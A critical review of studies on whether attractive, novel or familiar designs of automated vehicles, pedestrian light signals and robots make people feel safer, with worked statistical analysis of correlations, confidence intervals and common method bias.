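The UEQ's attractiveness scale is closer to "goodness" than to beauty. By this account, it would correlate with many other ratings even where looks mattered little. Pedestrians who meet a driverless pod for the first time also know little about it, so they may infer its safety in a similar way. However, the analysis cannot confirm which judgment comes first, since people might equally judge a product usable and then like it for that reason.

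Tuch, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *Is beautiful really usable?*, varied the looks and usability of an online shop separately and had 80 participants each use one of the four versions to find particular items. The shop's looks had no effect on how usable people found it, but its usability affected how beautiful they found it afterwards. This result, the opposite of the one with the cash machines, makes it more plausible that feeling safe with a vehicle could improve people's opinion of its design. *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability* notes that only a few experiments have varied the two separately, so which influence is stronger remains open.

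### A better-looking screen in a partly automated car

*In UX We Trust* (Frison, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019) reports a driving-simulator experiment, which *The DAUX Framework* (Frison, 2020) describes in detail. The participants were 48 students aged 19 to 26. Their simulated car steered itself along a motorway at 120 km/h, but they had to watch the road and be ready to brake. On each drive, the car came up behind 12 slower vehicles. It detected all of them for one group of students but missed three for the other group, and those students had to brake to prevent a crash.

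Every student made four drives, each with a different version of the touchscreen that controlled the phone, music and air conditioning. The screen was either "nice" or "ugly", and its buttons either worked normally or needed two to eight presses. The two looks came from a design class. In a small pre-test, the nice one scored 1.92 for attractiveness on the UEQ and the ugly one 0.45, which is closer to neutral than to ugly. After each drive, the students rated the car as a whole, and their ratings included answers to two questions about whether they had felt secure. The table gives the average ratings where the difference was statistically significant.

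| What changed | Felt security | Trust | Distrust | Attractiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car detected all vehicles / missed three | 3.24 / 2.10 | 3.91 / 2.55 | 2.34 / 3.56 | No significant difference |
| Buttons worked / were faulty | 2.82 / 2.52 | 3.40 / 3.06 | 2.80 / 3.10 | 3.36 / 2.96 |
| Screen was nice / ugly | 2.82 / 2.53 | No significant difference | 2.81 / 3.09 | 3.72 / 2.60 |

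The students felt more secure with the attractive screen, although its design had nothing to do with how the car drove. The difference was 0.29 on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval about 0.06 to 0.52), roughly a quarter of the difference that the missed vehicles made. This is the best evidence that an attractive design can make people feel safer. The students' mood on arrival can't easily explain the difference, because each student rated both screens, in random order.

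Something other than beauty may have made the students feel secure. They also rated the car as more practical with the nice screen (4.05 against 3.54). Both screens had the same menus, but the nice one may have been easier to read, which would have left more attention for the road. The experiment used only one nice design and one ugly one, so some other difference between them could explain the result.

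The correlations fit Hassenzahl and Monk's argument. Trust correlated at 0.59 with how good the students thought the car was, but its correlation of 0.27 with how beautiful they found it was not statistically significant.

The missed vehicles test the reverse influence, from safety to liking. They made the students feel much less secure but did not significantly lower their ratings of the car's attractiveness, which should have fallen too if feeling safe strongly affected liking. The test is not very sensitive, since it compares two different groups of students and measures attractiveness with only two questions. Still, it counts against the idea that people like a design mainly because they feel safe with it.

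Some students did not notice that the screen had influenced them. One trusted the car most when it had the nice, working screen "because the AV performed best here", although the automation performed equally well on all four of the student's drives. Frison warns that such impressions could make drivers rely too much on a car that needs supervision.

The evidence on whether looks changed how people drove is weaker. Among students whose car failed to detect vehicles, braking typically lasted about a fifth longer with the ugly screen than with the nice one when the buttons worked, which Frison takes as a sign of more careful driving. But when the buttons were faulty, braking lasted slightly longer with the nice screen, so looks had no consistent effect.

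### Different lights on the same pod

The Sydney study also changed a vehicle's appearance without changing how it drove. When Wang and colleagues asked participants to rank the four designs, step came first on average and wave second, both significantly ahead of the plain light band. Yet participants did not feel significantly safer with either than with the plain band. They felt significantly less safe with glow than with the plain band or step, and no other differences in perceived safety were significant.

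The comparison between designs does not support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that their designs made the encounter seem safer as well as more attractive. However, people who liked a given design more tended to feel safer with it. The result for glow fits the explanation based on clear signals, because some people misread its message.

The study could have missed a small benefit. Participants already knew from the plain band that the pod would stop, so the decorations could remove little further uncertainty. An improvement as small as the one from the attractive car screen would also be hard to detect with 25 people.

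### Robots that look human

Robots vary in appearance far more than vehicles do. Haring (2015) found that people's impressions of four types of robot differed significantly. In work by Haring and colleagues, people considered an android, a robot built to look like a real person, less safe than two plainer robots, a humanoid and Keepon. The humanoid has a roughly human shape but is obviously a machine, and Keepon is a simple robot that does not imitate a living creature.

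In his "uncanny valley" hypothesis, the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until a robot looks almost but not quite human and suddenly repels them. If he is right, making a robot look more human could make people feel less safe, even if its designers meant it to be attractive.

*I, Robot* offers another explanation, based on three studies in which people looked at pictures of mechanical, humanoid and android robots. Human-like robots seemed to threaten the distinction between people and machines. This threat accounted for the link between a robot's human-like appearance and the damage people thought it could do "for humans and their identity". Such damage is broader than physical injury, so a person could rate it highly without expecting the robot to injure anyone.

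In one experiment, people rated an android as safer after playing a trust game with it than before. Ratings based on pictures or a first encounter may therefore exaggerate how much appearance affects people who share a space with a robot for months. The comparison between real robots is also limited because an android, a humanoid and Keepon differ in size and movement as well as in looks.

### Friendly cars and dominant robots

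Friendliness is part of the UEQ's attractiveness scale, and it may matter more for perceived safety than beauty does. In *An Automated Vehicle (AV) like Me?*, Zhang, Esterwood and colleagues (2019) showed 443 US drivers four videos filmed from the front seat of an automated car. The car drove normally or aggressively, in sun or snow. After each video, participants rated the car's safety and rated its personality as if it were a person.

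Participants who saw the car as agreeable gave it average safety ratings of 2.65 to 2.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.40 to 2.50 among those who did not. They also rated it as safer when they saw it as conscientious or emotionally stable. Whether it seemed extroverted or open to new experience made no significant difference. A halo effect that spread to every quality would probably have linked these two traits to perceived safety as well. But the researchers didn't manipulate the car's personality directly. An aggressively driven car would seem both disagreeable and unsafe, so the way the car drove could explain much of the link between its perceived personality and safety.

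In *Safe Spot*, Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues (2024) used posture to vary the apparent personality of Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm mounted on its back. The "dominant" form trotted on extended legs with its arm raised, while the "submissive" form crawled on bent legs with its arm folded away. Both forms had a maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second and the same settings for avoiding obstacles.

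Twenty-one people who already knew of the robot each walked past it 32 times. In half the encounters they met it head-on in a corridor 1.2 metres wide, and in the other half their paths crossed. Afterwards, they rated its safety on the eight word pairs from the quiz study by Akalin and colleagues. The robot averaged 3.5 out of 5 with a submissive posture and 3.2 with a dominant one. The difference between the crossing and head-on encounters was just as large.

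Eleven participants had a more negative impression of the dominant robot, and several called it scary or intimidating. Some disliked the raised arm, which resembled a head at eye level and seemed to stare at them. One participant, however, preferred the dominant robot because the crouching one looked to them like an animal about to pounce.

These ratings do not show the effect of appearance alone, because the robot's gait changed along with its posture. One participant thought the crouching robot was slower and more cautious, and so more likely to detect people in time. Another worried that their swinging arms might touch the taller robot, which is a practical concern about space rather than a reaction to the robot's personality.

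Participants also behaved much the same with both forms of the robot. They kept about the same minimum distance from it in the corridor, and when they crossed paths with it, its posture made no significant difference to who went first. The corridor left little room to move further away, so an effect on distance could have gone unnoticed. Participants had more choice at the crossing, where they reached the middle before the robot in 81.5% of the encounters.

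## Novelty and stimulation

Novelty was the only UEQ scale that showed almost no connection with perceived safety in Wang and colleagues' Sydney pod study. Three of its four rank correlations lay between −0.02 and 0.01, and the one for glow was 0.27. For stimulation, the other hedonic quality, the correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.57. The novelty scale doesn't measure whether a machine is new to the person rating it, so unfamiliarity could still make people uneasy around driverless vehicles, which most have never encountered.

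### Inventive designs and unfamiliar machines

"Novel" can mean that a design seems inventive, which the UEQ measures, or that the rater has never encountered anything like it. A tram is a conventional vehicle, but it is unfamiliar to a visitor from a town without trams.

A design can also be new in one way and familiar in another. In the online study by Cumbal and colleagues, the most successful interface projected a zebra crossing onto the road in front of an automated bus. Few people have seen a bus do this, but most know what a zebra crossing means.

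*Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024) compared a pulsing light band, which was new to pedestrians, with flashing headlights, which human drivers already use. The study recorded whether and when people crossed, but not how safe they felt.

The pod in the Sydney study was more familiar to participants than a driverless vehicle would be to most pedestrians. The researchers had taught all participants beforehand what the light band meant. They had also modelled the pod on a real one that was collecting driving data in the same street, which most participants used often. If unfamiliarity makes people uneasy, this study was poorly suited to detect that effect.

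Participants rated all three decorated pod designs as significantly more novel than the plain band. But none of the three made people feel significantly safer, so comparing the designs gives no evidence that novelty makes people feel safer.

### What a correlation near zero allows

A correlation of zero in a small sample does not show that two things are unrelated. The usual way to work out the uncertainty is Fisher's method, which first converts the correlation r into a number z whose sampling error is roughly the same for every value of r:

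z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of people. With 25 people it is 1/√22, or about 0.213, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.213 ≈ 0.418 on either side of z. When r is zero, z is also zero, and the interval runs from −0.418 to 0.418, which converts back to correlations of about −0.40 to 0.40. The interval is very slightly wider for rank correlations.

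The results for wave and step are therefore compatible with a moderate correlation in either direction. People who find the lights inventive might tend to feel safer or less safe, and a study of this size could easily miss either tendency. The confidence interval for glow's correlation of 0.27 runs from −0.14 to 0.60, which also includes zero. Narrowing the interval around a correlation of zero to ±0.2 would take about 97 people, and narrowing it to ±0.1 would take about 385.

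The four similar correlations are probably weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because the same people rated all four designs, and someone who tends to give high ratings for novelty probably does so every time. The correlations average about 0.07. If four separate groups of 25 people had rated the designs, the interval around that average would have been roughly −0.14 to 0.27, but the true interval is likely to be wider.

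The study shows that novelty is less closely linked to perceived safety than dependability is, at least for the plain band. The interval for novelty ends at about 0.4, while the one for dependability starts at about 0.5. Poor reliability can't explain the near-zero results for novelty. The novelty scale had an alpha of 0.70, which would make a real correlation look smaller than it is, but correcting for unreliability doesn't change a correlation of zero.

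### Interest without agitation

Stimulation correlated significantly with perceived safety for every design except step. From this, Wang and colleagues concluded that attractive and stimulating lights are likely to make people in shared streets feel safer. The confidence intervals for the correlations are again wide (−0.16 to 0.59 for step and 0.23 to 0.79 for glow), so the differences between designs could be due to chance.

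Excitement and fear both raise arousal, and participants who felt more aroused tended to feel less safe (correlations between −0.39 and −0.56). But their arousal was almost unrelated to how stimulating they found the lights (between −0.09 and 0.25), probably because they took "exciting" on the questionnaire to mean interesting or fun. Thirteen of them described the designs in such terms in their comments.

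Pleasant feelings could explain most of the link between stimulation and perceived safety. Holding these feelings constant, with the same formula as for attractiveness, lowers the average correlation from 0.45 to about 0.15 (0.03 for the plain band, 0.27 for glow, 0.46 for wave and −0.17 for step). People who enjoyed the encounter seem to have rated both stimulation and safety higher, but it is unclear whether the interesting lights caused the enjoyment.

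### How novelty could both reassure and alarm

Novelty might both raise and lower perceived safety, with the two effects cancelling out. An inventive design may hold a pedestrian's interest or suggest that someone designed it with care. Seven participants in Sydney thought the designs were a deliberate effort to improve their experience, and one said that step seemed "meant to coexist with people around". Five found the projected waves calming. But inventive designs are often unfamiliar, and people may feel uneasy about something they can't yet interpret.

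Suppose that ratings of novelty correlate at 0.6 with interest and also at 0.6 with unfamiliarity. Suppose too that interest raises perceived safety with a strength of 0.4, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match, and that unfamiliarity lowers it equally strongly. The correlation between novelty and perceived safety is then

0.6 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0,

although either influence alone would produce a correlation of 0.24 or −0.24.

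The evidence that unfamiliarity feels risky is mixed. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication*, a 2019 review, describes an experiment in a parking garage where people felt safer in front of a manually driven car than an automated one. When the automated car had a light strip that showed what it was about to do, they felt equally safe with both. The difference without the strip could be due to unfamiliarity, but people may also have felt less safe because they couldn't see a driver's reactions.

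By contrast, respondents to a 2022 survey of 493 people in Australia saw less risk in crossing in front of an automated vehicle than in front of a human-driven one, and trusted the automated vehicle more, according to a summary in *Wait or cross?* (2026). They were answering questions about an imagined encounter and may have pictured a car that never gets tired or distracted.

Unfamiliar signals can be hard to interpret even when people like having them. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025), participants trusted vehicles more when the vehicles projected their intended paths onto the ground. But nine participants trusted a vehicle less whenever it changed what it was doing, because they couldn't interpret the new projection quickly enough. Some thought they would become more confident as they learned the signals.

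In Sydney, glow was the clearest case of a novel design making people uneasy. Eight participants took it as a request to give way, and one of them interpreted it as a polite "Excuse me, please move". Glow also caused significantly higher arousal than the plain band.

The misreading seems to have come from people's familiarity with the flashing lights of emergency vehicles. The researchers had taught participants about a flashing band, which was still on the pod, but not about a flashing body, so some people interpreted the body from their experience of traffic. Using blue instead of cyan may have strengthened the association. An inventive signal has no agreed meaning, and whether it reassures or alarms people may depend on what they think it resembles.

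Inventiveness could make people feel safer while unfamiliarity makes them feel less safe, so the two effects could cancel out, but the Sydney results give little evidence of this. The researchers did not measure how unfamiliar each design seemed. Unfamiliarity should have mattered least for the plain band, because participants had learned its meaning, so any benefit of inventiveness should have been easier to see there. Yet the correlation between the band's perceived inventiveness and perceived safety was −0.02. The simpler explanation is that how inventive a light seems has little effect on how safe people feel, though 25 participants are too few to settle the question.

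### Repeated encounters with vehicles

Researchers can study unfamiliarity more directly by having the same people encounter a machine repeatedly. In *Longitudinal Effects of External Communication of Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Kornmüller and colleagues (2024) had 24 people in Germany cross a virtual street on three days within a week. Only some vehicles had a pulsing cyan band. Participants rated their perceived safety from −3 to +3 on the four word pairs that the Sydney study later used.

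Average perceived safety rose from 1.77 on the first day to 2.38 on the third. This rise was larger than the difference the light band made (2.21 with it and 1.97 without). Part of the rise may have come from participants getting used to the headset and the task, which they also found less mentally demanding by the third day. In an online version, 28 people in Germany and the United States crossed the street using a mouse and keyboard, and neither the light band nor repetition had a significant effect on perceived safety.

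Several participants said they stopped paying attention to the lights as the study went on, but in their ratings they reported that the vehicles' signals increasingly influenced their decisions over the three days. Ratings of hedonic quality were also higher on the last day than on the first, so the signals did not become less appealing. A week may be too short for the appeal to fade.

In *Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, an earlier field study with three sessions, 21 participants held down a button while they felt safe to cross. With experience, they felt safe at shorter distances from a yielding vehicle if it had an interface showing its status, what it had perceived and its intention to yield.

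*Learning a Simple Directional eHMI* (2026) separates the effect of explaining a signal from the effect of experience with it. In virtual reality, 30 people encountered a car that sometimes had a cyan strip at the bottom of its windscreen. When the car was giving way, part of the strip brightened and moved according to where the pedestrian stood. Half the participants first watched a three-minute video about the signal. Everyone then completed 32 trials in random order, including some in which the car didn't stop, and after each trial rated their perceived safety on a seven-point scale.

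The table gives estimates for the encounters in which the car gave way, calculated from the coefficients of the study's statistical model.

| | Difference the strip made at the start | Change per trial without the strip | Change per trial with the strip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | −0.28 (not significant) | −0.13 | +0.08 |
| Explanatory video | +1.16 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

People who had watched the video felt safer with the strip from the beginning, and this advantage hardly changed. For the others, the strip made no clear difference at first, but its advantage grew by 0.21 points per trial and matched the video group's at about the seventh trial in the model's numbering.

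Only 0.08 of that growth came from people feeling safer with the strip, and the other 0.13 came from them feeling less safe without it. The paper presents the result as people gradually learning the signal, which is plausible, but they also seem to have learned to distrust a car that gave no signal. *Wait or cross?* summarises a similar 2021 finding by Bindschädel and colleagues, whose 51 participants became more cautious with automated vehicles that had no external interface when others had one.

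The effect of familiarity on perceived safety therefore depends on what people learn from the encounters. In the three-day study, the vehicles were programmed to brake for anyone standing at the kerb, and perceived safety rose. In the study with the windscreen strip, a car with its strip unlit might stop or drive on, and people without the explanation felt less safe with it over time.

Trial order can also cause changes over a session. *Randomised versus fixed trial order in repeated exposure VR studies* (Alam and Bazilinskyy, 2026) compared 50 people who met 40 street-crossing situations in individually random orders with 50 who met them in one fixed order. The average results were almost identical, and both groups reported that crossing felt unsafe for 34% of the time. But the fixed-order group's understanding of the vehicle seemed to improve faster. In the fixed order, vehicles that stopped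 happened to be more common early on, and lit interfaces more common later. The difference in improvement was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for how many trials of the relevant kind each person had already met. The three-day study and the study with the windscreen strip both used random orders, so this problem should not affect their main results.

### Repeated encounters with robots

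Unease around robots also tends to fall with repeated exposure, though some of the measures are doubtful. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), a study of remotely controlled robots, discomfort ratings fell significantly over the experiment, which the researchers took to mean that people felt increasingly safe. However, they used the 2017 scale, on which a robot scores higher for discomfort if it merely seems strange, so ratings could fall as the robots became familiar even if people felt no safer. The safety questionnaire from the quiz study has a similar problem because one of its eight word pairs is unfamiliar / familiar.

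The rescue-robot study *Integrating Perceptions* concludes the opposite, that repetition made the people the robot carried feel less safe, but its own ratings contradict this. The robot carried 31 people along a short route while 30 others watched it go by, and everyone experienced each of three driving modes twice. The carried group's average safety rating rose from 3.58 to 4.11 on a five-point scale, while the bystanders' average stayed at about 4.3.

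The conclusion is based instead on a calculated safety index, which fell from 0.88 to 0.83. The index combines the robot's distance and speed with a number fitted to each person's ratings. If that number was the same for both trials, as the paper's description suggests, the index can only have fallen because the robot moved differently. The ratings are better evidence of how people felt, and they suggest that people became more reassured.

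Interest in a robot may fade while other judgements stay the same. *Will People Enjoy a Robot Trainer?* (2026) followed one runner through five training sessions with a robot that set the pace. His rating of fun dipped slightly after the first session, but his trust in the robot stayed about the same. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), a robot encouraged people to get up during breaks from sitting, and fewer stood up immediately in the second session than in the first. The researchers suggest that the robot's novelty had worn off, or that people felt less need to be polite to it. Both results suggest that a robot can seem more engaging in a first session than it will later, though neither concerns perceived safety.

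*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which people played a game with a robot in three sessions. They formed an impression of its competence within two minutes, and that impression remained stable. Impressions of how threatening a robot is may take longer to settle, as they did for the people who rated an android as safer after playing a trust game with it.

### Ratings from a first encounter

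A rating after one encounter partly reflects how well people can interpret a design without practice. If the study with the windscreen strip had stopped after one trial, the strip would have seemed useless to people who had been given no explanation and clearly reassuring to those who had watched the video.

The same problem affects comparisons between designs. Cumbal and colleagues gave their 118 viewers no explanation of the interfaces. The design with the zebra crossing, green light band and pedestrian symbol scored much higher on user experience than one with a cyan light band and moving "eyes". Many viewers found the cyan design unclear, and one waited until the bus visibly braked because "the blue lights did not give me the feeling that it was safe". Participants in Sydney, who had learned what a cyan band meant, felt as safe with the band alone as with wave or step.

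The more useful kind of test depends on who will meet the vehicle. Ratings from people who have not had the vehicle explained to them are relevant to a tourist who comes across it once. For people who live on its route, researchers need ratings from later encounters, and a week-long study can't show how safe residents will feel after a year.

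## What correlated ratings can show about a design

Each correlation in the Sydney pod study compares different people's ratings of a single design. The correlations therefore can't show whether people feel safer with more attractive designs than with less attractive ones or, if they do, whether attractiveness is the reason. A design team would need evidence of both to conclude that making its next vehicle more attractive would make people feel safer.

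### Three raters and two designs

Suppose that three people each rate a plain light and a decorated one on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rater | Plain: attractiveness | Plain: perceived safety | Decorated: attractiveness | Decorated: perceived safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

For each light, the people who like it more also feel safer with it, and the correlation is +1. But the decorated light is more attractive on average, and all three people feel less safe with it than with the other light. A team that relied on the correlation to choose the light that feels safer would pick the wrong one.

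Such numbers could easily arise. Rater C may give high marks to everything, while rater A is hard to please. The decoration may appeal to all the raters but make it harder to see that the vehicle is stopping.

The +1 is a between-person correlation. A within-person correlation compares each rater's own two sets of ratings. It is −1 here because every rater's attractiveness score rises by 2 from the plain light to the decorated one, while their safety score falls by 2. Pooling all six pairs of scores gives −0.2, which is hard to interpret because it mixes the two comparisons.

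*Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) describes a standard way to calculate within-person correlations. In effect, the method subtracts each person's average from their ratings and then fits one slope for everyone. Wang and colleagues instead calculated correlations separately for each pod design, so people who give high ratings throughout can affect the results. This could not happen in the quiz study, where Akalin and colleagues used the within-person method.

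Wang and colleagues could also calculate within-person correlations, since all 25 participants rated all four designs. These would be more precise than correlations for a single design, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.23 instead of ±0.40 for correlations near zero.

Even a within-person correlation between liking and perceived safety can arise when every design has the same average scores, so it is not quite a comparison of designs. This could happen if half the participants loved the glowing pod and felt safe with it, while the other half hated it and felt unsafe. Each person's liking and perceived safety would then rise and fall together across designs.

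To calculate a between-design correlation, researchers average each design's ratings over all raters and correlate the averages. Monk and Lelos (2007), in *Changing only the aesthetic features of a domestic product*, describe an early example in which 156 students rated 26 cash machine layouts. Average beauty and average usability correlated at 0.6 across the layouts. The confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.8 because the relevant sample size is the number of layouts, not the number of students. With only four designs, as in Sydney, even a correlation of 0.9 would have an interval from about −0.5 to almost 1.

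Correlations across products can agree with correlations across people. Hassenzahl and Monk calculated the link between beauty and usability both ways and found the same pattern. But they complained that researchers seldom choose products systematically or test whether a finding holds across products.

*The Designometric Perspective and the Psychometric Fallacy* (2025) extends this criticism to the questionnaires. Developers usually test a scale's reliability on differences between people, even though the scale is meant to compare designs. In a simulation, scales that scored as highly reliable on the usual test were effectively useless for ranking designs. The safety scale's alpha of 0.94 in Sydney is therefore little evidence that the scale can be used to distinguish one light from another.

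### What differed between the pod designs

The comparisons of average ratings are the more relevant evidence from Sydney. The table lists the statistically significant differences between pairs of designs, after correction for the number of pairs.

| Rating | Significant differences |
| --- | --- |
| Perceived safety | Glow lower than baseline and step |
| Attractiveness | Wave higher than glow |
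| Stimulation | None |
| Novelty | Baseline lower than glow, wave and step |
| Dependability | Glow lower than baseline |
| Pleasant feelings | Step higher than glow |

No decorated design was rated significantly more attractive than the plain band on the UEQ, and none made people feel significantly safer. The pairs of designs that differed in perceived safety did not differ significantly in attractiveness. Wave was rated more attractive than glow, but people did not feel significantly safer with it.

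Dependability fits better, since people rated glow as less dependable and less safe than the baseline. This comparison covers only one pair of designs, and the two questionnaires overlap, but it does at least show a difference between designs.

Participants' rankings of the four designs suggest that they preferred step and wave to the plain band. Wang and colleagues report a very strong result for these rankings, with a test statistic of 51.3, but the average ranks they publish imply a much weaker one. Those averages were 2.80 for the baseline, 3.04 for glow, 2.32 for wave and 1.84 for step, where 1 is best. The test they used, Friedman's, measures how far the averages lie from 2.5, the value expected if nobody had a preference:

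15 × (0.30² + 0.54² + 0.18² + 0.66²) ≈ 12.7.

Step's lead over the baseline is then of borderline significance by a common follow-up test, and wave's is not significant. The participants probably liked step best, but less clearly than the paper suggests.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their approach could make the lights more appealing and interesting, and that this also made the encounter feel safer and more pleasant. They have some reasons for this. People in a shared street are often strolling or chatting, so an enjoyable signal may matter more to them than to someone hurrying across a road. Attractiveness correlated with perceived safety for all four designs. Participants also compared the designs directly in interviews, and 14 of the 25 found the decorations reassuring. Sixteen used the lights as spatial cues, for example to judge which parts of the ground were safe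 to stand on.

The plain band was also a hard baseline to beat because participants already knew what it meant. The paper's discussion section says only that attractive and stimulating lights are "likely" to make people feel safer, a reasonable hypothesis for an exploratory design study.

The interviews and the average ratings have to be weighed together. A decorated design reassured some people and made others uneasy, and for glow the unease was stronger on average. For wave and step, any benefit was too small or too uneven for this study to detect. The final conclusion rests on a correlation across people, which does not show that one design was an improvement over another.

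A comparison of averages can detect a benefit even in a small study. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces*, fewer than 20 people gave clearly higher safety ratings when several vehicles projected their intended paths than when the vehicles had no interface. Without the projections, eight participants were unsure whether a vehicle would yield, and five hesitated to walk on because they feared a collision. The projections gave them information they had lacked, whereas the decorations in Sydney mostly repeated a message people already knew.

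### Moods, habits and personality

If attractive lights don't make people feel safer, the halo effect, overlapping questions or the way researchers collected the ratings could explain the correlation. Participants in Sydney filled in both questionnaires at one sitting, so their mood, their form-filling habits and their wish to seem consistent could have affected both sets of answers. Psychologists call this common method bias.

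*Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024) reviews many such influences. Some people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, and some prefer the ends of a scale. In a 2001 study of 14 attitudes among consumers, five response habits of this kind accounted for 27% of the variation in how strongly the attitudes correlated. Question position has a smaller effect. Unrelated questions correlated at 0.09 when next to each other and at 0.04 when six questions apart.

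The UEQ's mixed word order partly protects against people who always tick towards the right, because their scores end up near zero. They would score high on the safety scale as Wang and colleagues list it, where the positive word always comes second. This habit would add noise but little correlation. The mixed order doesn't help with people who read every pair properly and lean towards the nicer word.

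Personality can also affect ratings. In the quiz study, Akalin and colleagues gave participants a ten-item personality test before they played. People who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, felt less safe with the robot (a correlation of −0.56) and less in control (−0.74). With 27 participants, the confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.8 to −0.2. Some of the link may come from similar wording, since the personality test had items about being "relaxed" and getting nervous easily, and the safety questionnaire included the pair anxious / relaxed.

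Suppose that neuroticism had the same link with perceived safety in Sydney and that anxious people also liked the lights less, with a correlation of −0.3. Neuroticism alone would then create a correlation between attractiveness and safety of

(−0.56) × (−0.3) ≈ 0.17.

Neuroticism, at least as this short test measures it, could contribute to the correlation of 0.62 found for the plain band but could not explain all of it. To do so, it would have to correlate with attractiveness more strongly than −1, which is impossible. Wang and colleagues did not measure personality, so neuroticism's actual contribution is unknown.

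Men in the quiz study also felt safer than women, averaging 3.67 out of 5 over the five rounds, compared with 3.06 for women. Such a difference between groups can add to a between-person correlation if the groups also differ in how much they like the machine.

These influences matter much less when researchers compare the average ratings that the same people give to different designs. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), in which 116 people rated two chatbots, points out that a shared influence cancels out when researchers subtract each person's rating of one product from their rating of the other. This works if the influence is equally strong for both products. A wish to please the researchers might affect the two ratings unequally, because participants may guess which design the researchers made. In Sydney, that wish would have favoured the decorated pods, but participants still did not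 rate them as safer.

### How large the bias might be

Podsakoff and colleagues combined seven analyses of the sources of variation in questionnaire answers. On average, the quality that a question was meant to measure accounted for 41% of the variation, the method of measurement for 24%, and random error for most of the rest. They also compared published correlations, mainly from workplace research. Correlations between two desirable qualities were about 1.65 times as large when one person rated both as when different people rated them. They were 1.21 times as large when both ratings were collected at the same time as when they were collected at different times.

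Dividing the Sydney figure of 0.62 by 1.65 would reduce it to about 0.38, but this correction is probably too large. A colleague can only guess how satisfied someone is with their job, so correlations between different people's ratings may be too low, while those between one person's ratings may be too high. The problem is worse for perceived safety, because a bystander can't feel a pedestrian's fear.

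Bozionelos and Simmering (2022), in *Methodological Threat or Myth?*, argue that researchers worry too much about bias from the measurement method. They count variation that comes from the method as bias only when there is enough of it to lead to a wrong conclusion. Different influences can cancel out, and unreliable scales make correlations smaller, which offsets some of the inflation. In a 2016 simulation they cite, scales with alphas of about 0.9 produced inflated results only when the method accounted for more than 60% of the variation. They also reviewed 1,710 studies from six journals and found that statistical checks rarely detected a serious problem. Podsakoff and colleagues reply that several of the popular checks are questionable, so passing them proves little.

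The argument about unreliability is correct only when two qualities are related, because unreliability can't shrink a true correlation of zero. If the qualities are unrelated, any influence that raises or lowers both ratings will still make the ratings correlate.

The average figure of 24% gives a rough idea of the size for the pod. Suppose that one shared influence accounts for 24% of the variation in every answer, and that attractiveness and perceived safety are otherwise unrelated. Every attractiveness pair then correlates at 0.24 with every safety pair, and there are 6 × 4 = 24 such combinations. With the alphas that Wang and colleagues report, the totals of the two scales have variances of about 25.7 and 13.6 (taking each pair's variance as 1). The correlation between the scales is

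24 × 0.24 / √(25.7 × 13.6) ≈ 0.31.

That is half the correlation for the plain band, so an influence of average size would explain much of it, but not all.

The novelty ratings provide a check on this estimate. The same calculation for novelty gives a correlation with perceived safety of about 0.36, but the four observed correlations average 0.07. A general habit of giving high marks was therefore probably weaker than in the example. Mood is harder to rule out, because a cheerful person might well choose "pleasant" and "relaxed" more readily but have no reason to prefer "inventive" to "conventional".

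### Twenty-four correlations

Wang and colleagues tested 24 correlations between perceived safety and the UEQ scales, six for each design. They report a correction for multiple tests when comparing pairs of designs, but none for the correlations. The usual threshold for significance allows a 5% chance of a false alarm per test. If all 24 true correlations were zero and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

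1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71.

However, only about one false alarm would be likely, and 19 of the 24 correlations were significant. Chance can't plausibly explain most of them.

A correction for multiple tests would mainly affect the weaker results. The Bonferroni method divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which here raises the smallest significant correlation from about 0.40 to 0.59. All four correlations for dependability would pass, along with three each for attractiveness and perspicuity, but none for stimulation. Holm's method, which is less strict but gives the same overall protection against false positives, would probably keep the correlations between stimulation and safety for glow and wave.

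Multiple testing is therefore a smaller problem here than mistaking differences between participants for differences between designs, because a correlation can remain significant after any correction and still come from the participants' moods.

### Experiments that could show cause

To find out whether attractiveness makes people feel safer, researchers have to change how a design looks while keeping its behaviour and message the same. Experiments on usability show why correlated ratings can't predict the result. In *The influence of design aesthetics and user state in usability testing*, Sauer and Sonderegger (2011) had 60 people do typical tasks on either an attractive or an unattractive mobile phone. People rated the attractive phone as more usable but took longer to complete the tasks with it. In *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability*,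 however, better usability raised usability ratings and better looks did not, as in Tuch and colleagues' study of an online shop.

A factorial experiment changes two or more things and tests every combination. *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) had all 111 participants experience a robot speeding up and slowing down, each at a short and a long distance, and rate it after every combination. *eHMI for All* combined the presence or absence of an external interface with three kinds of road user and three levels of distraction, giving 18 combinations. The same people took all the roles because separate groups would have required an impractically large sample.

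For the pod, researchers could combine plain or attractive lights with early or late braking. If attractive lights raise perceived safety by the same amount either way, looks have an effect that doesn't depend on when the pod brakes. If they help only when the pod brakes late, people may be relying on looks because they lack other information. The study would need several attractive and several plain designs so that one unusual light couldn't determine the result. A separate group should first confirm that the attractive and plain lights are equally clear.

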